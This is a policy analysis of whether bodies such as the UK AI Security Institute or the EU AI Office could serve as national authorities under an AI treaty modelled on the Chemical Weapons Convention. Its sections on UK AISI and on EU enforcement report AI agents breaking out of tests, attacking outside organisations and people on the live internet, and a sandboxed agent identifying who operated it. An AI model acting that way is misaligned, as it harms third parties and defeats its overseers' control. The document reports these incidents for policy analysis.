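# Existing national AI bodies as candidates for the national authority under an AI treaty

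## What a treaty national authority does

A national authority is the body that a state designates to carry out a treaty at home and to deal with the treaty's international organisation. Arms control treaties that cover private industry depend on such bodies because an international organisation has no direct authority over companies. It cannot fine a firm that hides a factory, or enter the factory unless the state allows it. Governments may one day agree a treaty of this kind on artificial intelligence, and many of them already run an office that tests, registers or regulates AI systems. Whether one of those offices could serve as the national authority depends first on what the role involves. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, provides a long record of national authorities at work.

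The Convention bans chemical weapons, and 193 states have joined it. Many of the chemicals that could help to make a weapon also have legitimate uses. Some go into ballpoint ink, flame retardants and insecticides, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Information and Overview of the Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations (CWCR)*, the American rules for industry. So the treaty allows the industry to continue but monitors it. Companies report what they make, states pass the reports on as formal declarations, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, visit plants to check the declarations. India's national authority says in *Fundamental Provisions*, its guide to the treaty, that national measures matter so much because this regime is intrusive and reaches into private firms.

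### What the Convention requires of a state

The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces Article VII of the convention. Under paragraph 1, a state must forbid people and companies on its territory to do what the treaty forbids the state itself to do. It must back the ban with penalties that also apply to its citizens abroad. According to the site's *Article-by-Article Analysis*, the negotiators took "penal" legislation to include civil and administrative penalties as well as criminal ones. They also agreed, as a compromise, that a state need not apply its law to what its corporations do in other countries. An AI treaty with the same compromise would fail to cover a developer that rented computers in a country outside the treaty, which is much easier than moving a chemical plant there.

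Paragraph 4 requires each state to "designate or establish" a national authority as its focal point for liaison with the OPCW and with other states, and to notify the OPCW of its choice when the Convention enters into force for it. The other paragraphs require the state to give other members legal help, put the safety of people and the environment first, report its implementing laws, keep secret any information the OPCW gives it in confidence, and assist the OPCW's staff.

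On its own, paragraph 4 describes a body that does little more than pass on messages. The heavier work comes from Article VI, which requires a state to file an initial declaration within 30 days of joining, file further declarations after that, and give inspectors access to the plants the treaty covers. Each state needs someone to prepare the declarations and meet the inspectors.

### The working tasks

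The OPCW's *Model Decree on the Establishment of a National Authority* (2008), a template for governments, lists eleven functions that a state must be able to carry out. Several concern chemistry and trade, such as controlling imports. Five would apply to AI with little change.

The authority's first job is to collect declarations from companies. Companies will not report their production figures every year unless they have to, so an OPCW checklist for legislators calls for a national law that makes reporting to the authority mandatory. The model decree would go further and let the authority's secretariat require any person or firm to hand over relevant information.

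Next the authority checks the declarations and sends them to The Hague. The OPCW's *National Implementation Framework* (2019), a guide for national authorities, lists submitting declarations as an obligation, but checking them for discrepancies beforehand only as a best practice. It also advises states to compare information from different sources and to make plants keep the records behind their figures. Whether a state catches a false figure before forwarding it therefore depends on how diligent the state is.

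The authority must arrange inspectors' entry and look after them during their visit. India's authority, for instance, checks the list of inspectors and the equipment they bring, and escorts them. In a challenge inspection, which another state demands because it suspects a breach, India's authority also negotiates "managed access", an arrangement that lets inspectors see what they need while the site protects unrelated secrets.

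Confidentiality is a separate task because the authority receives both trade secrets from companies and material from the OPCW about plants in other countries. The danger with the OPCW material, according to the American analysis of Article VII, is that a government might pass it to its own chemical firms to give them a competitive advantage.

The last task is to ensure that breaches are punished, which the authority seldom does alone. Under the model decree, when it suspects a violation it works with the national enforcement authorities, which in most countries will be the police and prosecutors.

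### Who does the work

The Convention does not specify the body's form. Under the OPCW's commentary on its model decree, states have "the widest discretion" over size, structure and mandate, and they have used it.

India's Parliament created a new body to serve as the national authority. Under the Union of India's *The Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* (2000), the central government appoints the authority's chairperson and directors and controls it. The authority can call for information from anyone and issue binding directions, including orders to close a firm or stop its electricity supply. Stopping the supply to a data centre would shut it down. But most of the Act took effect only in July 2005, eight years after the treaty entered into force.

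The United States divided the job between agencies, and the Commerce Department does most of the work that a company would notice. The statute, in govinfo's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, makes the State Department the national authority and sets up an interagency group to work with it. An executive order of June 1999 then made Commerce responsible for the main industry regulations and allowed it to obtain warrants for inspections. The order also assigns suspected crimes to the FBI. A chemical company therefore files its declarations with Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, and a Commerce official leads the American team that accompanies OPCW inspectors at the plant.

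Britain's national authority under the Chemical Weapons Convention is in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, according to the department's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. China's is a joint meeting of ministries, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In Portugal, the OPCW reported in 2008, the foreign ministry was the national authority, but the authority's secretariat worked inside a scientific research institute, which supplied the technical knowledge. Portugal's arrangement is a precedent for giving an AI testing institute a part in a treaty without making it a regulator.

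Because states have so much freedom over the form of their national authority, nearly all have named one. The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) counts national authorities in 192 of 193 member states as of July 2025, all but Somalia. Fewer states had the laws to support them. Only 130 had legislation covering all the "initial measures", the minimum that the OPCW expects even of a country with no chemical plant to declare, and 27 had reported no implementing legislation at all. Full legal provision for inspectors' access existed in 118. Some of the remaining states have no plant to inspect, so the shortfall in that last figure overstates the failure. However, the figures rely on states' own reports, and the OPCW has had to query some of the answers. A government can name an authority by letter, but powers over companies normally need a statute. We would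 therefore learn very little from a count of states that have "designated a national authority" for AI.

### What an AI treaty would add

No AI treaty now in force requires a state to have a national authority. There is a technical literature on how states might verify an agreement if they reached one, and a few of its terms recur below.

A training run is the long computation in which a developer's computers adjust an AI model to a large mass of data. It produces the model weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Large runs take place in data centres, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines as physical spaces that house compute, or processing power. The paper explains that a treaty would ideally ban dangerous AI development directly, but that nobody understands the dangers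 well enough to write that rule. It therefore uses compute as a proxy and proposes making sure that chips are not used for large training runs.

The proxy requires a compute threshold, which *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes as the amount of compute above which a violation becomes possible. A treaty could express it as the total number of arithmetic operations in a run (FLOP) or as the speed of the machines (FLOP per second). The Convention has similar thresholds. For example, a plant site that makes more than 200 tonnes of certain ordinary organic chemicals must be declared and may be inspected.

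AI declarations would differ from chemical ones in what they contain. A chemical declaration lists tonnages and plant sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes declarations that would include model weights, training and usage data, and training code, as well as details such as how heavily the hardware was used. These would cover both the model itself and how to make it. The paper also proposes technologies to preserve confidentiality, and it describes a declaration of who owns compute as less sensitive than one of how they use it. Even so, an AI authority might have to guard information worth far more to a thief than anything in a typical chemical filing.

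These proposals offer little on who would do all this inside each country. *How to Catch a GPU* divides an international agreement into rules, institutions and technical mechanisms, but covers only the mechanisms and leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* does not focus on institutional details either. That scope is reasonable for engineers, but a national authority deals mostly with the frictions they leave out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* comes closer with a remark that, in nuclear arms control, the International Atomic Energy Agency verified multilateral agreements, while the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other through their own national institutions. A two-party AI treaty on the US-Soviet model would need national bodies that could inspect abroad as well as receive inspectors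 at home. The discussion here assumes an international inspectorate, because the Convention's national authorities work under that arrangement.

### A test case and five tests

Giving each candidate the same hypothetical task makes them easier to compare. Suppose a company trains a model above a treaty's compute threshold in a data centre rented from another firm. The treaty organisation asks about the run, and the national authority has five days to obtain the company's declaration, check it, and admit international inspectors to the data centre.

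The company in this case may not be cheating. It may only be slow, or its lawyers may doubt that the treaty covers the run. Five days is short by the Convention's standards for paperwork, but a data centre's owner can give the space to another customer as soon as a run ends, and may not keep the records for long unless ordered to.

The authority first needs the *power to compel data*, meaning a legal right to demand documents, answers or model access, with a penalty for refusal. This power has to cover both AI developers, who know what they trained, and data centre owners, who know which chips ran and for how long. A law that covers only developers would miss the owners. A body that relies on voluntary agreements may get everything it asks for while firms cooperate, but the state must still meet its treaty obligation when they don't.

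The authority then needs *technical staff* to check the declaration. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the threshold is 5 × 10²⁵ operations and that the run used 20,000 chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second at full speed, but chips in a real run spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. If they achieved 40 per cent of full speed, the total is 20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or roughly 6.2 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. If they achieved 30 per cent, the total is 4.7 × 10²⁵, which is below it. The legal result therefore depends on a utilisation figure that the company supplies, and officials cannot usefully check the declaration unless they can test that figure against the data centre's own logs.

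The inspectors must now get into the building, so the authority needs *power of entry*, a legal right to go into premises and examine equipment or records, with or without a warrant. A right to demand documents from the developer is not enough, because the building belongs to the data centre's owner. The owner may not object to the treaty but may still have other customers whose work inspectors should not see. The authority could rely on another agency's power of entry, much as the State Department leaves warrants to the Commerce Department, provided that agency will act within the five days.

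*Independence* is harder to derive, since Article VII does not mention it and India's authority is by statute under government control. The authority needs it because it has to check developers' figures. An office that depends on a developer's goodwill for access to its models has a reason not to find fault with those figures, and so does a ministry whose minister wants the developer to beat its foreign rivals. A government may also block inspections. India's Act lets the central government refuse an inspection of a chemical weapons production facility on grounds of national security or economic interest, and a government might well think the same grounds apply to its leading AI company. The test case plainly requires the authority to be independent of the companies it checks. How much further its independence should go is open to argument, because the authority is by design part of the state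 whose promises it helps to keep.

The fifth test, *protection of secrets*, covers everything the authority collects. The authority must be able to keep weights, code and customer records secure. It must also have the legal right to pass some of them to a foreign organisation, because a statute that forbids all disclosure would protect the company but prevent the treaty from working.

### The rival answers

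The existing bodies have different strengths, and the case for each tends to begin with the test it passes most easily. An evaluation institute, a government body that tests AI models but does not regulate their developers, has people who understand training runs. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the leading example. Its American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025 and then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026. Those who put legal force first will prefer a regulator such as the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has a filing system through which companies already submit information about algorithms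 and generative AI services to the state.

The view opposed to all of these is that a treaty is a matter between governments and belongs with a ministry, which can speak for the state and call on other departments. If a government finds no single office adequate, it could create a new authority, as India did for chemicals, or divide the tasks, with a ministry dealing with the treaty organisation, a regulator compelling disclosure of the data, and an institute checking the calculations.

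## The case for an evaluation institute: the UK AI Security Institute

The best reason to designate an evaluation institute as the national authority is that its staff can test a company's technical claims themselves, including figures such as the utilisation figure in the worked example. An authority that cannot check such figures can only forward them. The institute's staff also understand how developers build models, and developers already give them early access to new ones.

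UK AISI probably fits this description better than any other body. It has tested frontier models since November 2023, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its hundred or more technical staff include former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to the Mint column *AI oversight*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit its pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities and note that safety non-profits around the world have adopted its testing tools. It also has the kind of foreign contacts a treaty would require. Since December 2025 it has coordinated an international network on measuring and evaluating advanced AI, whose ten members include the United States, the EU, Kenya and Singapore, according to the debate in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026).

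The institute's founders had something close to verification in mind. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023) lists, among possible projects, methods for checking whether a company complies with British or foreign rules on AI. It says that most tests of advanced models take place inside the companies, where no government can verify the results, and suggests that the institute could act as a "trusted intermediary" for information that companies will not share with one another.

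Developers' trust in the institute seems to depend on its lack of regulatory power. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the defence think tank RUSI, says developers are reluctant to give the EU AI Office access because it is a regulator. RUSI mentions this in passing and offers no evidence, but it is plausible. A company that shows an unfinished model to an institute gets free expert testing at very little risk, but it risks more if the tester can fine it.

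However, as a national authority, UK AISI would have a duty to help punish breaches, which would give developers the same reason to be wary of it as of the EU AI Office. The institute would keep its expertise, but developers might be less willing to work with it.

### A research body inside government

The institute's founding document is a policy paper that ministers presented to Parliament in November 2023. The paper is not an Act and gives the institute no legal powers. It states that the institute "is not a regulator", will not declare any system safe, and will not be responsible for decisions to release a model. Companies and other bodies exchange information with the institute voluntarily, within existing privacy and data law.

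The AI Security Institute describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its website still listed it there at the end of November 2026, although by then the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, was working from the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of government. Ministers can move or redirect a body of this kind without Parliament's approval. Parliament's oversight of it is also weak. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) asked in July for a meeting with the institute, and complained in September that one had been confirmed only that week.

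None of this prevents the UK from designating the institute as its national authority, provided that an AI treaty leaves states as free to choose as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. The institute would have difficulty later, when it had to obtain something from an unwilling company.

The institute's remit is also narrower than a treaty would need. It evaluates models, does safety research and passes information between governments, companies and researchers. The evaluations planned in its founding paper cover dangerous abilities such as help with cyberattacks or weapons, effects on society, the strength of a model's safeguards, and the chance that people lose control of it. They do not cover how much compute a company used to train the model, which is the first thing an authority would need to know under a treaty with a compute threshold.

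### How it gets access, and to what

Voluntary agreements with the major developers give the institute access to new models before deployment, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The institute also tests models after release. A UK government factsheet explains that it then works with the companies to strengthen their safeguards. For cyber tests, its staff sometimes work with some of a model's safety filters switched off so that they can measure what the model can do, including tasks it would normally refuse.

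In April 2024 the British and American institutes also signed an intergovernmental deal to test models jointly and share access to them, as the AI Security Institute announced at the time. The American government still restricted British access two years later.

The institute receives a model to test, whereas a treaty declaration would give the number of chips, the dates and the utilisation for the training run that produced it. Its staff could study a model for a month without learning any of those figures. If the model were much more capable than its declared compute suggested, that would be a reason to ask questions but not proof of a false declaration, because better training methods can also produce a stronger model from the same compute.

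### What its tests have found

In April 2026 the AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. It used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, and longer simulations of multi-step attacks. The institute reported continued improvement on the challenges and significant improvement on the simulations. Within days, ministers wrote in an open letter to business leaders that Mythos was substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model the institute had assessed before, and that the institute estimated frontier capabilities were now doubling every four months instead of every eight. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* also reported the institute's caution that the tests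 took place under controlled conditions and that the testers gave the model explicit instructions and access to the system.

A cyber evaluation in July 2026 shows more about what sort of authority the institute might be, because part of it went wrong. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, describes a security challenge that staff gave to AI agents, which are models that carry out a series of actions on a computer without a person approving each one. Staff ran the challenge 122 times across several models, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. In 10 of the runs, about 8 per cent, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations.

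The institute's security team discovered this on 28 July, when it noticed unusual transfers of data leaving the research systems, and it contained the incident within about an hour. The 8 per cent is not an estimate of how often any particular model would behave this way in ordinary use, because the runs pooled several models on one challenge under deliberately permissive conditions. Still, few outsiders could have produced this finding, and the institute published it within a week although it was embarrassing, which counts in its favour because an authority that reports its own failures would be valuable. But the episode also counts against the institute, because agents under test had acted against outsiders before its staff noticed, and a national authority might have to guard a company's model weights on systems like these.

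In an earlier experiment, in April, the institute's engineers put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Despite their countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed part of the institute's research timeline. The experiment is less worrying than the July incident because the engineers were looking for this sort of leak.

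### The main objection, and the government's reply

UK AISI's advice can carry a lot of weight with a Prime Minister, but the institute cannot make a company hand over a model or make anyone act on its findings. In April it found a model with unprecedented hacking ability, and the state's public response was to warn businesses to improve their security. In November its directors wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham. He told MPs that the institute believed, without being certain, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, as the Associated Press reported in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

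MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made the objection formally on 18 November in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). They call the institute's work invaluable but say that, while companies cooperate only by choice, Britain cannot count on seeing new models early, hearing about incidents, or getting a company to act when it disagrees with the public assessment of its model's safety. They identify ten gaps in British law, including the lack of statutory powers over model access and of any power to stop a deployment. They recommend a bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from the institute, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

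The government has answered that the voluntary system works. On 16 June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, before their release, and that it had used this access to identify risks in advance (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Henry de Zoete, one of the institute's two directors, made a similar case to MPs in September. He wrote that the "trusted relationships AISI holds" allow it to test a range of models that represent jumps in capability across the industry, in a letter quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*.

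The institute's record partly supports this reply, since companies handed over their most sensitive models for years without any law requiring it. However, those companies found early testing useful, and they might not benefit from a treaty declaration. A developer that had trained a model above an agreed limit would gain nothing from helping the authority prove it. An authority needs its legal powers mainly for such companies, and the institute's record contains no comparable case.

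### Ministers on legislation

The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but the party held back in government. Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, answered a July 2025 parliamentary question about whether ministers planned to give the institute statutory powers. She replied for the government that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems at the point of use, and did not offer the institute any such powers.

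Ministers' language changed in the summer of 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI agents broke out of tests. On 4 August, according to ITPro's *Reports*, it seemed the government might consider regulation. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to the chair of the business committee that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", but he did not commit to any. He was firmer on 12 October in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College London, where he said, "We will legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan, 2026).

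The measures that accompanied the speech were more modest. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the government promised to explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament, to better protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services against AI, including systems that escape human oversight. It also said it would look at how organisations could report near misses, and would later give details of its support for AI verification, which means checking claims about how companies develop and test their systems. Narayan said developers should not release a system whose risks they cannot control, but he had no power to enforce this.

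No bill on frontier models had followed by the end of November. On 30 November Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. The only bill he named was the cyber security bill, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. That bill matters a little for a future treaty, because it brings data centres within the scope of British cyber rules and requires reports of serious attacks within 24 hours. A government that already regulates data centres would find it easier to add a duty to report large training runs. The current reporting duty covers attacks on the data centre but not customers' training runs.

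### The loss and return of American models

While British ministers were deciding whether the institute needed legal powers, the American government showed that a single directive could interrupt its access to models. RUSI's account starts in early June 2026, when the White House issued an executive order setting up a voluntary preview of new models for the US government, ahead of any other partner. On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic an export control directive to suspend all access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The directive applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company found it simpler to cut off every customer. The restrictions were temporary.

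Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and did not give it to the UK AI Security Institute. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. The company did not explain why. De Zoete told MPs that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had the model. He added that the institute had not lost all pre-release access, since it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that same month.

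On 22 September, OpenAI and Anthropic launched further models, and Politico reported that the White House had asked them to withhold new models from the institute until American authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story was republished by Business Standard as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A senior American official told Politico that the companies were American and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The stated aim was for the US government to test the models first, not to exclude the British permanently, which would explain how the institute came to test Astra.

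Lutnick's June directive was an order under export control law. The September press accounts describe a request and cite no legal order behind it, and the companies do not seem to have demanded one. They had seen one developer withdraw its products in June and had little reason to test whether the government would insist.

The institute regained its access as informally as it had lost it. The Telegraph reported on Sunday 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its request, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). Spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. The next day Narayan announced that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models. He said a recent summit with King Charles had helped bring ministers and technology executives together, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate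 AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

It is uncertain how much access the institute regained. The model Narayan named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but the reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. Ministers had never confirmed that the institute lost access more widely, so they had no need to list what it regained. Narayan warned that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" has to be realistic about how permanent such an arrangement is.

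### An authority where the developers are not

A British law requiring access to models would help when a company is merely unwilling to give it. It would have done less in June, when an American company faced an American order. The business committee acknowledges that most of the advanced models come from firms with headquarters in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. If Parliament demanded a model that Washington had forbidden the company to share, the company would have to break one country's law, and it would probably break Britain's.

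Yet the episode damages the institute less as a national authority than as an evaluator. An evaluator wants to see the best models wherever they come from, while a national authority is responsible for its own territory. If the United States joined an AI treaty, an American authority would collect Anthropic's declarations about its American data centres, and the British authority would deal with data centres in Britain. Losing early access to Mythos 5.1 would not have stopped the institute from doing that. The harm would come more slowly, as staff who no longer saw the newest models lost the expertise that made the institute worth designating.

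The June directive poses a harder problem for the treaty itself, because it barred every foreign national from two models and an international inspectorate would consist largely of foreign nationals. Unless the treaty and the American law implementing it overrode such orders, Washington could bar inspectors from a model just as it barred customers.

The test case is harder when it crosses a border. Suppose the data centre is in Britain, the developer is American, and the treaty organisation's question reaches UK AISI on a Monday. The institute's staff know whom to call, since by de Zoete's account they talk to the industry daily. If the company has only been slow, it may send its declaration by Tuesday. But if its lawyers doubt that the treaty applies, the institute can only keep asking. If the US government wants to review the material first, the deadline will probably pass, given that twenty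 days separated the launches of 22 September from Narayan's announcement.

The owner of the data centre is a further obstacle, because the institute's agreements are with developers. The owner has other customers and no particular reason to care about the institute's goodwill. Without a legal demand, the owner could reasonably refuse to release its logs or admit inspectors, and the institute could not overrule it.

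If the institute received the logs, its staff could compare the chips' recorded activity with the company's utilisation figure and judge whether that figure was plausible. The institute is the strongest candidate for this work, but another part of the state would first have to obtain the logs. Parliament could give the institute the power to obtain the logs itself. Developers would then be dealing with a regulator, and the early access that made the institute a strong candidate would no longer depend on their goodwill.

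## The case for a regulator with binding powers: the EU AI Office

The European Union has a regulator of frontier models, the EU AI Office. It enforces the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, and companies that withhold information from it risk a fine. Britain would also have a regulator of frontier models if Parliament gave UK AISI the power to obtain a data centre's logs.

When a national authority forwards a declaration, it vouches to the other states in the treaty that the figures are true. An office that can only ask questions is poorly placed to do this, because a company loses nothing by leaving out a training run. If a regulator can demand the records and punish false answers, the company has a reason to be accurate before anyone checks. The regulator still needs technical staff, because a company will not fear a fine for a false figure if it expects nobody to notice.

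### From notification to fine

Most of the Act's rules for models apply to the provider, roughly the company that develops a model and puts it on the market under its own name. The scope rule in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also covers American and Chinese companies that offer models in Europe. Article 88, reproduced on the website *EU AI Act*, gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce these rules and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office.

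The first step already resembles a treaty declaration. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model counts as posing "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm in the Union, once its training compute passes a threshold. *EU AI Act Article 3*, a guide for companies, gives that threshold as 10²⁵ operations. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The 20,000 chips in the earlier worked example would pass 10²⁵ operations at any utilisation above about 6.4 per cent, so the company could not avoid notification by claiming 30 per cent instead of 40. It could still argue that its model poses no systemic risk, but the Commission decides whether to accept that argument. The Commission may also designate a model on its own initiative. The provider can ask for a reassessment six months after a designation.

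The Commission also has the power to compel data. Under the text in RGPD's *Article 91*, it may request the documentation that the Act requires providers to keep and anything else it needs to assess their compliance. An annex to the Act requires that documentation to include training compute and training time, which UK AISI does not get when a developer hands it a model. The AI Office may talk to the company before sending the request, but it doesn't have to. Each request must state its purpose and a deadline, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Act sets no minimum period for a reply.

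If the answers are insufficient, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it may evaluate the model itself. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it must first consult the European AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. The Commission can then request access to the model's source code, or to the model through an API, the interface other software uses to send it requests.

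The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a procedural regulation of 20 July 2026, allows the Commission to ask for the model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. Outside experts may carry out the evaluation, and the provider can object to an expert who lacks independence or the required expertise. The Commission sets the deadline for access in a formal decision, which the provider can challenge in the EU courts. The decision stays in force during a challenge unless the court suspends it.

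Article 93 lets the Commission request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The provider can offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them binding. Article 94 gives the provider a right to comment before a measure takes effect. The provider normally has at least ten working days to do so, though the Commission can act sooner in an emergency. The July regulation adds interim measures. The Commission may keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an infringement appears likely at first sight.

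The European Commission's *Article 101* sets fines of up to 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the Act's substantive rules. It can also do so for ignoring a request for information, answering it falsely or incompletely, or refusing access to a model. A treaty authority would need these information and access penalties most, because it could impose them without first proving that the company had trained a prohibited model.

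A company has the most room to contest this last step, the fine. The Commission must send the company its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, and give access to its file while protecting other companies' secrets. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. These procedures are normal for a regulator, but they would take months. A treaty organisation wants an answer in five days, and within that time the fine can influence a company only as a threat.

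### Whether the Office may enter a building

For general-purpose models, the Office has no power to enter premises, though Article 92 lets it examine the model itself.

In July, the Union amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), as the Omnibus is formally known, gave the Office inspection powers for certain AI systems. In the Act, a model is the trained program and a system is a product built with one, such as a chatbot. The new powers cover systems whose maker, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model, with exceptions for areas such as policing and critical infrastructure. They also cover systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. The Omnibus did not change Articles 88 to 94, which cover enforcement for models.

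The new powers are strong where they apply. Officials may enter a company's business premises in the Union, copy data, question staff and seal rooms. If the company obstructs them, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. If national law requires a judge to authorise the inspection, the judge checks that it is neither arbitrary nor excessive but may not challenge the need for it. During the negotiations, Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* compared these powers to those in competition law, under which Commission officials have long searched company offices.

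The Office could not easily use a chatbot inspection to look into a training run. To inspect, it must suspect a breach of the rules on systems, and a recital to the Omnibus forbids it to use one power to get around the limits of a related one. *Article 75a* also restricts entry to premises "of the operator concerned", and the definition of an operator includes providers, importers and distributors but not a firm that rents out computers. If a developer leased a locked hall in someone else's data centre, lawyers could argue over whether the hall counted as the developer's premises, but the owner's control room and power meters almost certainly would not count.

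The July regulation provides for access to hosting infrastructure, which is the closest thing to entry for models. But this access depends on the provider to supply it, and it concerns the computers that host the model, which may not be the ones that trained it.

### What the Office has done with its powers

The Office's enforcement powers over models took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties they enforce. Full enforcement for models already on the market before August 2025 begins only in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

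The first formal requests for information followed within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq to 29 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers before the Office, describes the Office's approach until then as very cooperative. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to some of the most advanced developers and asked about security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the Office.

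The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which could cause confusion. Under the new rules for AI systems, a company does not have to answer a simple request, although it risks a fine if it answers falsely. Article 101, which applies to models, has no such exception and covers any failure to comply with an Article 91 request, so a company that stayed silent because of the title would be taking a considerable risk.

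By 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The article says the replies concerned safety and security, which doesn't quite match Mondaq's account of who was asked what. It also notes that a request does not establish an infringement. The Chinese replies are interesting for a treaty because a European office had put formal questions to companies from a rival power and at least some had answered. Those companies presumably answered because they want to sell in Europe.

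In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent broke out of a test and attacked the software platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily disclosed documents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. These requests may well belong to the August set on security, since the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, described their subjects in almost the same terms.

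No public account shows how fully the companies answered, so the episode shows that the Office will use its power to question companies but gives little evidence of what it can obtain that way. The Commission has fined large American companies under other laws. In July it fined Google a total of €890 million for breaching EU competition rules for digital platforms, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). An executive at the software company Veeam, quoted in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), expects corrective orders under the AI Act to outnumber major fines in the first year.

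The Office is also trying to depend less on what companies tell it. It has opened an anonymous channel for whistleblowers at AI companies, and another for firms that build products on someone else's model and suspect its provider of breaking the rules. An insider's report could be the quickest way to learn of an undeclared training run. The Commission is also building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment, which cites the German news site Heise. This would make the Office's work more like UK AISI's.

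### A regulator inside the Commission

The Act defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission, not a separate agency, and any reference to the Office legally means the Commission. The Office has no board of its own to protect it from the commissioners, who are politicians, and the Commission formally decides whether to fine a company.

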